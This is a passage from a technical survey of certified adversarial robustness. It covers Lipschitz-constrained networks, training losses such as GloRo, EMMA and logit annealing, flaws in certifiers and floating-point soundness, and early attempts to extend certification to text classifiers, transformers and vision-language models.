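The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so a network made of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz. For an affine layer, the constant is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. Dividing the weights by that factor gives the layer a constant of 1, but the product may still greatly overestimate the constant of the whole network. For example, one layer might keep the first coordinate and shrink the second to a tenth, while the next does the reverse. Each has a constant of 1, but together they shrink every vector to a tenth of its length. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector. Training can keep the weight matrices orthogonal by computing them from free parameters with a suitable formula, or by using an optimiser that moves only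 between orthogonal matrices.

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but inactive neurons shrink both the signal and the gradient. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) explains that a 1-Lipschitz layer cannot enlarge the gradient during backpropagation, so any shrinkage accumulates and the first layers learn very slowly. These networks therefore often use the MaxMin activation, which sorts values in pairs. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's norm.

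The last layer allows a more precise certificate. If the layers before it have a combined constant K and w_i is the weight vector for class i, the margin between classes y and i has a Lipschitz constant of at most

K_yi = K · ‖w_y − w_i‖₂.

For K = 1 and orthogonal weight vectors of length one, this is the usual √2. Singla and colleagues kept the unit length but dropped the orthogonality requirement, under which changing one class's weights also changed those of every other class. On CIFAR-100, this raised a 15-layer network's clean accuracy by 4.80 points and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 4.71 points.

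### How temperature distributes the gradient

The margins of a 1-Lipschitz network are so small that cross-entropy is nearly the same for a certified example as for a misclassified one. In an ordinary network, by contrast, margins grow so large that the gradient of cross-entropy fades.

The temperature T controls this. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax turns the two-class loss into log(1 + exp(−M/T)), and the remaining gradient factor is

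1 / (1 + exp(M/T)).

At a margin of 0.2, which is needed to certify ε = 36/255, the factor is 0.45 at the usual temperature of 1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.1. For an example misclassified by the same amount, the factors are 0.55 and 0.88. The misclassified example therefore influences training only 1.2 times as strongly as the certified one at temperature 1, but 7.4 times as strongly at 0.1. An ordinary network can largely undo the choice of temperature by growing its weights, but a fixed Lipschitz constant prevents this.

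For example, suppose the inputs are points on a line and the sign of a single score determines the class. The score has a slope of at most 1, so its absolute value is a certified radius. In the positive class, 90% of the examples are at 9 and 10% are at 0. In the negative class, 90% are at 1 and 10% are at 10. Each small group is a distance of 1 from the large group of the other class, so the margins of these two groups can add up to at most 1. The table gives the margins that minimise cross-entropy.

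| Temperature | Margin of the large groups | Margin of the small groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4.00 | −3.00 | 90% |
| 1 | 2.34 | −1.34 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 100% |

At temperature 1, the best solution misclassifies the small groups to give the large ones wide margins. At temperature 0.1, the best solution classifies everything correctly, but the largest certified radius falls from 2.34 to 0.61.

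Béthune and colleagues, who multiply the logits by τ = 1/T, describe both ends of this trade-off. At high temperatures the loss is approximately log 2 − M/(2T), so minimising it maximises the average margin, where misclassified examples have negative margins. They prove that the classifier with the highest average margin can have an error rate arbitrarily close to one half, even when the classes do not overlap. Low temperatures bring training accuracy closer to its maximum but increase the risk of overfitting.

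In experiments on CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues found that changing the temperature traded clean accuracy against robust accuracy in small networks. With suitable settings, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy. They therefore attribute these networks' reputation for inaccuracy at least partly to the default temperature.

### Losses with a target margin

The hinge loss builds the required radius into the objective:

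max(0, m − M), with m = √2 · L · ε.

The hinge loss is zero exactly when the certificate covers radius ε, and it gives every other example the same gradient, so an example that just misses the target margin m has no more influence than one that is badly misclassified. Raising m has a similar effect to raising the temperature. Once m exceeds every margin the network can reach, the loss is linear in the margin, and minimising it again maximises the average margin.

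Offset cross-entropy is a smooth version of the hinge. It subtracts m from the true class's logit before applying the temperature:

T · CE( softmax( (F(x) − m·e_y)/T ), y ),

where e_y is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. With two classes this equals T · log(1 + exp((m − M)/T)), which approaches the hinge loss as T falls to zero. The gradient factor is 0.5 at M = m whatever the temperature, so the offset moves the centre of the loss from the decision boundary to the certification threshold. With T = 1 and m = √2 · L · ε, offset cross-entropy is a verified loss in the sense of the earlier sections, because M − m is a proven lower bound on the margin.

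Brau and colleagues note that higher temperatures help at large radii but reduce clean accuracy more. A comparison in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fits this pattern. An older network, from the paper that added the temperature to this loss, certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255, while the 2025 paper's own network certifies 42.5%. But the older network's clean accuracy is 71.6%, ten points lower than the newer one's. The architectures also differ, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

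### GloRo: an extra class for uncertified inputs

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turned certification into part of the classification task. Their method, GloRo, adds one more class with the logit

f_⊥(x) = max_(i≠j) [ f_i(x) + ε·K_ji ],

where j is the predicted class. This is the highest level any rival could reach relative to the predicted class within the perturbation region. If the predicted class's logit is higher still, no rival can overtake it, and the prediction is robust at radius ε. If the extra class wins, the network abstains.

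Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of outputs, and the extra class is never the correct label. GloRo computes the Lipschitz constants from the current weights instead of forcing each layer to be 1-Lipschitz. Because the constants appear in the loss, gradient descent lowers them along with the errors. Leino and colleagues got better results from a variant whose loss is the clean cross-entropy plus a penalty on the difference between the outputs with and without the extra class.

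Suppose the true class has a logit of 0.50, its two rivals have 0.35 and 0.10, and ε·K_ji is 0.20 for both. The extra logit is 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, which exceeds the true class's logit, so the network abstains. The softmax gives the true class, the two rivals and the extra output probabilities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.19 and 0.29. Because the extra logit moves with the nearest rival's logit, the gradient pushes that rival's logit down with a strength of 0.24 + 0.29 = 0.53, compared with 0.19 for the other rival.

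A global Lipschitz constant limits the slope everywhere, including in regions far from any data. Leino and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of points, this limit need not reduce the number that can be certified. If a classifier certifies every point at radius ε using only local slopes, any two points with different predictions are more than 2ε apart. One can then build a score that grows in proportion to the distance from a boundary midway between such points, and the score's global constant certifies the same points. The theorem does not show that training finds such a classifier, or that the product of the layers' constants would be tight enough to certify it.

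### EMMA: a separate target for every rival

With many classes, a loss that focuses mainly on the nearest rival class is inefficient, because pushing that class's score down can let another class take its place. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that early in training, the nearest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of TinyImageNet images, compared with about 10% for CIFAR-10.

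Their loss, EMMA (efficient margin maximisation), raises every rival's logit at once:

−log( exp(f_y) / Σ_i exp(f_i + ε_i·K_yi) ), with ε_i = (f_y − f_i)/K_yi, cut off below 0 and above ε.

For the true class, ε_i is zero. For a rival class, the quotient is the radius within which the current network is certified against that rival. If the rival's logit is higher than f_y, ε_i is zero and the logit enters the loss unadjusted, as in ordinary cross-entropy. If f_y is higher, but not by enough to certify radius ε, the rival's adjusted logit equals f_y. Once the margin is large enough to certify ε, ε_i equals ε.

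In the example, the adjusted rivals have logits of 0.50 and 0.30, and the gradient lowers them with strengths of 0.35 and 0.29, a much more even division than GloRo's. The optimiser must treat ε_i as a constant. Otherwise the adjusted logit of an uncertified rival would be f_y, and that rival's own logit would receive no gradient.

Hu and colleagues compared EMMA with the better GloRo variant at a radius of 36/255. On their own architecture, LiResNet, EMMA raised certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on TinyImageNet, so the gain grew with the number of classes. On a plain convolutional network the gains were 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8, which fits the explanation less well. The architecture made a larger difference than the loss. With the same loss, a 12-block LiResNet certified 66.3% of CIFAR-10 images, while the plain network certified 59.2%. LiResNet adds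 a single linear convolution to the input of each block, which makes the block's Lipschitz constant easy to bound tightly.

These changes made deterministic certificates possible on ImageNet, with 45.6% clean and 35.0% certified accuracy. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute, far less time than randomized smoothing needs.

### Rewarding margins beyond the target

Singla and colleagues proposed certificate regularisation, which subtracts the certified radius from the loss:

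CE(F(x), y) − γ · max(0, M/√2).

The first version of the term lacked the cut-off at zero and put so much weight on misclassified examples that the radii of correctly classified ones stayed small. The version with the cut-off, combined with a new activation function, raised a 15-layer network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 by 5.81 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.29 points.

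Singla and colleagues argue that cross-entropy alone stops widening margins once the loss is small. This explanation fits low temperatures better than the usual temperature of 1. In a comparison of three losses, Lai and colleagues found no training example with a margin above 2.0, and at that margin the two-class gradient factor is still 0.12. The term added to cross-entropy may help mainly because it gives correctly classified examples more influence relative to misclassified ones.

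Lai and colleagues object to certificate regularisation because its gradient switches on abruptly when an example becomes correct, and because it keeps favouring examples whose margins are already large. They also show that the gradient with respect to the true class's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. This last point depends on the choice of variable, since the gradient with respect to the margin is constant. Their alternative, logit annealing, reduces the gradient for examples with large margins:

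−T · (1 − p_y)^β · log p_y, with p = softmax( (F(x) − ξ·e_y)/T ).

Here p_y is the true class's probability, and the usual settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. Without the factor (1 − p_y)^β, the loss is offset cross-entropy.

The next table compares how strongly each loss raises the margin of a two-class example, measured by the size of the loss's derivative with respect to M. The network is 1-Lipschitz, the target margin is 0.2, and γ is 0.5. Cross-entropy at T = 0.1 is multiplied by T, as the offset version is.

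| Loss | M = −0.2 | M = 0.1 | M = 0.4 | M = 1.0 | M = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hinge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Offset cross-entropy, T = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GloRo | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| EMMA | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
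| Certificate regularisation | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Logit annealing | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

Differences within a row matter more than the overall scale, which the learning rate can partly offset. Logit annealing treats all examples with margins up to about 0.4 almost equally and has little effect once the margin reaches 2.0. A margin of 1.0 already corresponds to a radius of 0.71, five times the smallest target radius of 36/255, so the loss continues to widen margins far beyond what that target requires.

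### The capacity argument for annealing

Lai and colleagues justify the annealing factor by arguing that a Lipschitz network has only a limited capacity for large margins. The argument uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of at least τ, and linear in between. It also uses Rademacher complexity, written R below, which measures how well a family of functions can match random signs on the n training examples. The argument has five steps:

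1. A standard theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected ramp loss on new data is at most the training ramp loss plus 2R + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).
2. The ramp loss is 1 on every misclassified example, so the expected ramp loss is at least the error rate on new data, P_e.
3. Together these give: training ramp loss ≥ P_e − 2R − 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).
4. For a network with Lipschitz constant L, R is at most L/τ times the average length of the training inputs. A small L can therefore make R small, which raises the lower limit on the training loss.
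5. If τ is the largest margin in the training set and γ = 1/τ, the average certificate regularisation term equals the ramp loss minus 1, so it has a lower limit too.

Lai and colleagues conclude that a network can't enlarge every margin indefinitely, and that training should leave examples with large margins alone and concentrate on the rest.

The inequality is much weaker than this conclusion. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 28. With L = 1 and τ = 2, step 4 allows R to be up to 14, and the lower bound in step 3 is around −27. The ramp loss is never negative, so this bound excludes nothing. Even when the bound is positive, it applies only to the average over the training set. It does not show that reducing the margin of one example frees capacity for another, or that (1 − p_y)^β is a good way to divide the capacity.

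The example on the line shows a more direct reason for a trade-off, which is that certified regions with different predictions cannot overlap. This constraint limits margins only where examples of different classes are close together, and it holds however many parameters the network has.

### What annealing adds in experiments

The experiments support logit annealing better than the theory does. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with annealing. These medians evidently leave out misclassified images, which make up about half of the test set. The radii varied most with certificate regularisation (variance 0.100, compared with 0.080 for annealing and 0.073 for cross-entropy), which is consistent with the claim that it enlarges margins that are already large.

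Lai and colleagues also changed only the loss on a ten-layer network:

| Dataset | Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 16.1% |
| TinyImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 10.3% |
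| TinyImageNet | Logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 11.6% |

The annealing factor may contribute little to these gains. When Lai and colleagues varied β from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7%, and at 108/255 it fell from 17.2% to 16.1%. They did not report β = 0, which would remove the factor. The temperature and the offset, both older ideas, could account for most of the improvement over plain cross-entropy.

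On ImageNet, changing only the loss of a LiResNet raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at a radius of 36/255 and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255. Adding a different pooling layer and a new type of orthogonal convolution produced the network Lai and colleagues call BRONet, which reached 37.6% and 19.6%. The change of loss accounted for more than half of the total gain at both radii. BRONet's full objective combines annealing with EMMA, which controls the few layers that are not 1-Lipschitz by construction.

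### Generated images and larger networks

Training on additional images generated by diffusion models improves certified accuracy more than any of these changes to the loss. Hu and colleagues used diffusion models trained only on the original training set, so the new images contain no outside data. These images raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 66.9% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.3% to 41.5% on CIFAR-100. A better image generator and four million images raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 70.6% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10, and two million images raised it from 37.6% to 40.7% on ImageNet.

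Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. BRONet used four million generated images, which is 80 times the original 50,000, or more than six doublings. At that rate it would have gained over 30 points, but it gained less than eight, so the rate does not hold for generated images at this scale.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, show why more data matters for large networks. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results.

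| Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger network is more accurate but certifies fewer images at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which robustness on the training images does not carry over to new ones. If so, capacity is not the main limit on this dataset, because a network with too little capacity would also fail on the training images.

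LipNeXt is an architecture designed for size. Its optimiser multiplies each orthogonal weight matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, one that changes sign when transposed. Such an exponential is always orthogonal, so the product is too. Since each update is small, the first few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough, and once per epoch the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. (Whether approximations of this kind can invalidate certificates is a question for the next section.)

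LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a small share of its channels by one pixel in each of four directions and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

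On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt trained without generated images reached 55.9% clean and 40.3% certified accuracy with one billion parameters, and 57.0% and 41.2% with two billion. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 49.3% and 37.6% without generated images and 52.3% and 40.7% with them, so a few million generated images gave BRONet nearly the same certified accuracy as a network more than 20 times as large. In a smaller experiment with 400 classes and a radius of 1, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while adding layers beyond 64 did not help.

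LipNeXt uses the EMMA loss from 2023, so its gains come from the architecture, the optimiser and the size of the network. Hu and colleagues did tune the objective to the radius, training separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, each with a maximum training radius 1.5 times as large. At a radius of 1, the two-billion-parameter network had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. Randomized smoothing still gives much higher certified accuracy at this radius, with 42.2% for Horváth and colleagues' smoothed 50-layer network.

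## What the guarantees cover and where they stop

Critics of robustness certificates object that real attackers need not stay within the radius ε, that a stable prediction can still be wrong, and that the proof assumes exact arithmetic while the program rounds its numbers. Nearly all the results so far come from image classifiers, so it is unclear how far the methods extend to other tasks.

### Norm balls and real attackers

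Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their case rests on four premises:

1. A certificate covers only changes up to a stated size in a stated norm.
2. Real attackers can make other changes, such as rotating or shifting an image.
3. An input that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate too.
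4. The word "guarantee" leads users to expect general protection, so they may neglect other defences.

A norm ball can leave out even a one-pixel shift of an edge. Suppose the left half of a 32 × 32 colour image is black and the right half is white. Moving the edge between them by one pixel changes 96 colour values across their full range, an ℓ2 distance of 9.8. The largest of the usual radii for Lipschitz-limited networks is 108/255, or 0.42. Cullen and colleagues also prove that a certificate in one norm may give little protection in another, as with the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii compared earlier.

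Some argue that a published radius also helps attackers by showing them where not to search. This matters mainly if the attacker lacks the network's weights, since anyone who has them can compute the radius.

Mangal and colleagues had defended norm balls two years earlier as a minimum requirement, because a network that fails on changes nobody can see also fails under any broader definition of a harmless change. They doubt that anyone can define similarity of meaning precisely enough for a proof. A second network could judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once. Researchers can often adapt existing methods to changes that a formula describes. For example, a verifier can handle rotations of an image by working with the interval of allowed angles, even though the rotated images do not form a norm ball.

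These positions are compatible, since Mangal and colleagues argue that norm robustness is necessary and Cullen and colleagues argue that it is not enough for security. The premise about misled users has the weakest support because it rests on an analogy with differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, rather than on a study of people who rely on certificates. Mangal and colleagues note that few practitioners use certified defences.

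### Stable predictions can be wrong

Certified accuracy on a test set counts only correct predictions, which researchers can identify because they have the labels. For new data, Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy over the whole distribution of natural inputs is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of size up to ε. They assume that the true label never changes within ε of a natural input, so natural inputs with different labels must be at least 2ε apart. For every input that counts towards the score, both the prediction and the true label stay the same when an adversary moves the input by up to ε.

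A test set only estimates this figure. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true certified accuracy is no more than

√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

below the score on n independent test images. At 95% confidence, this allowance is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 images and 5.5 for 500. The formula assumes that nobody used the test images to choose settings, although papers on certified training often do. New inputs must also come from the same distribution as the test images.

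Even then, the score is an average and does not show whether the prediction for a particular new input is right. A deployed system can run the certifier on each input it receives and abstain if the certified radius is below ε. Mangal and colleagues prove that if the attacker moved the input by at most ε, any prediction that passes this check matches the prediction for the original input. The original is within ε of the received input, so the certificate covers it.

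This result depends on the size of the attack. Suppose an attacker moves a cat picture by 0.6, to a point that the network classifies as a dog with a certified radius of 0.3. A check at ε = 0.3 accepts the prediction. The certificate is valid because every input within 0.3 of that point gets the label "dog", but the attack was twice the maximum assumed in the check. Cullen and colleagues agree that the prediction cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified norm and radius, so the main question is whether a defender can know the attacker's limit.

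The check also certifies a wrong prediction on an unaltered input if that prediction is stable. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) report that 46.1% of a CIFAR-10 network's predictions were certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, and 36.0% were both certified and correct. About 22% of the certified predictions were therefore wrong, which is lower than the network's overall error rate of 42%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, only about 0.4% of the certified predictions were wrong.

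An attacker can also make the system abstain. If an input's certified radius is only ε, an attack of size ε can move it to a point that fails the certification check. Guaranteeing that the system still answers generally requires a certified radius of 2ε at the original input. Certified accuracy at ε therefore overstates how often a system with this check is guaranteed to answer correctly under attack.

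### Errors in the certifier

A proof protects a running system only if the certifier's code is correct. Tobler and colleagues found several flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo, the Lipschitz method that adds an extra class for uncertified inputs.

GloRo uses power iteration to estimate the largest factor by which each weight matrix M can stretch a vector. Power iteration repeatedly replaces a vector v with MᵀMv, which turns it towards the direction of greatest stretch, and then computes ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. This ratio can't exceed the true maximum, so the estimate approaches it from below, and if the resulting Lipschitz constant is too low, the certified radius will be too large.

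Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM and computes the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is never less than the largest stretch. Each replacement squares the largest stretch, so the method takes one more square root per step. The table compares the two methods on a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so the true value is 2. Power iteration starts from (1, 1).

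| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If power iteration starts from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 however long it runs, and the certified radius is twice as large as it should be.

The worst failure came from a bug in this calculation. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. When the length is much smaller than 10⁻⁹, the resulting vector is too short, so the code underestimates the stretch. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This left the network's outputs essentially unchanged, but the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test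 images.

Another bug certified any input with equal logits at every radius, even though such an input is exactly on a decision boundary. In a separate failure, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant zero for a network with extremely small weights.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The new certifier calculates with exact fractions. On their CIFAR-10 network, it gave a certified accuracy only 0.22 points below the original code's, so the original was nearly right for a network that nobody had tampered with. They conclude that the original code is good enough for training, but that a verified certifier should check the final network.

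A similar precaution applies to LipNeXt, whose optimiser keeps its weight matrices only approximately orthogonal between corrections. If each of 64 layers could stretch a vector by a factor of 1.001, the whole network could stretch it by a factor of 1.066, and a certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 would overstate the radius by 6.6%. Computing an upper bound on each layer's stretch after training, and using those bounds in the certificate, would correct the error.

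### Rounding in the network itself

An exact certifier can still give a false certificate if the network it describes runs in floating-point arithmetic. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 instead of 1. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that the slack in Lipschitz certificates does not always absorb such errors. In the three networks from the Dafny study, however, Murray found counterexamples only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and found none at the standard radii for any certified test image.

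The danger is much greater if an attacker supplies the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in single precision the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the exact certifier certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found that 24 of these certificates were false. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of its total.

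A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this problem, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore requires

margin > Lε + E,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of that margin and E bounds the effect of rounding over the whole perturbation region. The table gives certified accuracy under this rule. The last column uses a more precise run of the network to measure rounding errors and tighten E.

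| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic | Single precision | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because the inputs have large norms relative to the certified radius, which makes E large relative to Lε. In these tests, double precision caused no loss, while half precision left no certificates.

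Verifiers based on interval or linear bounds have the same problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but change their predictions under a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested failed to detect this. The order of additions can vary between runs on parallel hardware, so a complete proof would have to cover every order the hardware might use.

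### Training controllers and text classifiers

Certified training has reached some tasks beyond image classification, including reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards which actions to take. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues pass the entire set of perturbed inputs through a controller and penalise the size of the resulting set of actions. This penalty resembles the pressure on interval widths in IBP training. In the best case, they could verify controllers for input perturbations nine times as large as with standard reinforcement learning, which has no robustness training.

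A natural measure of change in text is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. IBP cannot handle insertions and deletions directly because it needs inputs of fixed length. Even with replacements alone, a box that allows any character to change at any position contains every text of that length.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses a Lipschitz constant instead. Its method, LipsLev, represents each character as a vector. One edit adds a vector, removes one or swaps one for another, so the longest vector and the largest distance between two vectors limit the edit's effect. LipsLev multiplies this limit by bounds for the later layers to find the most that one edit can change the margin. During training, it divides each layer's output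 by that layer's constant, which keeps this change at or below 1. A margin of 2.4 therefore certifies two edits.

For each dataset, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The exact figures come from trying every possible edit, which on AG-News means up to 85,686 variants of a text. The Fake-News results cover only 50 texts.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Exact, one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
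|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% |

Outside Fake-News, the certificate misses much of the networks' actual robustness, but it takes milliseconds to compute, while exhaustive search took about 29 seconds per text on AG-News. The training constraint is essential. In a separate test on SST-2, ordinary cross-entropy training gave 86.1% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy, while LipsLev gave 65.6% and 10.7%. These networks have a single convolutional layer. Extending the method to transformers, the architecture behind large language models, would require a bound for attention and another for tokenizers, which group characters before the text reaches the network.

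### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens, where the weights depend on dot products between the vectors. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. A version with numbers in place of vectors shows why. Let the output for token i be

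f_i = Σ_j p_j x_j, with p_j proportional to exp(a · x_i · x_j),

where a is a positive trained weight. At x_i = 0 all N tokens get equal weight, and the derivative of f_i with respect to x_i is

a · Var(x) + 1/N,

where Var(x) is the variance of the token values. For the tokens 0, t and −t with a = 1, the derivative is 1 at t = 1, 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100. A small change in x_i shifts weight between two distant values, so the output moves further the further apart they are.

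*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the Lipschitz constant is finite if the inputs are bounded, and that this is a mild restriction because real models have a finite set of possible inputs. But a finite constant can be far too large for a useful certificate. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025) trained a 145-million-parameter language model with a Lipschitz bound below 10. It reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of less than 10⁻²⁶³. The true constant may be far smaller, but the certified radius has to be computed from a proven bound.

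Changing the attention mechanism is another option. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) introduces a transformer that is provably 1-Lipschitz in the token being processed when the context is fixed, and has a finite Lipschitz constant for changes to the context. This is a theoretical result about an architecture and does not provide a certified language model.

### Language and vision-language models

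Randomized smoothing avoids the problem with attention because it needs no information about the layers. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply it to models that answer questions about images. They add noise to the image, keep the text prompt fixed and collect many answers. Another language model, called the oracle, sorts the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless, and the usual formula gives a certified radius for the majority class.

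The oracle can make mistakes. If it errs at the same rate η in both directions, and q is the lower confidence bound on how often it reports the majority class, then the true probability of that class is at least

(q − η) / (1 − 2η).

For q = 0.9 and η = 0.05, this is 0.94. Seferis and colleagues show that q is a safe lower bound whenever q exceeds one half and η is below one half. This result assumes that the errors are symmetric. If the oracle labels 10% of harmful answers as harmless but never makes the opposite mistake, then when it labels 90% of answers as harmless, only 89% are. The certificate also covers only changes to the image, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who edits the prompt.

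Seferis and colleagues apply smoothing only at inference and leave training unchanged. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certification as most applicable to individual components that process perceptual inputs such as images. It says certifying a whole system, including text generation, remains difficult.

There is little work on certified training objectives for large language models. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still presents LipsLev, which has a single convolutional layer, in its section on certified language models. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that a procedure called debiasing substantially increases the share of examples with certificates. Those certificates cover non-adversarial variations of the prompt and allow a stated rate of failures, so they do not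 rule out a deliberately chosen harmful prompt. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) instead certifies generated text against data poisoning, by bounding how many training examples an attacker must corrupt to change a model's output or to cause a particular harmful one.
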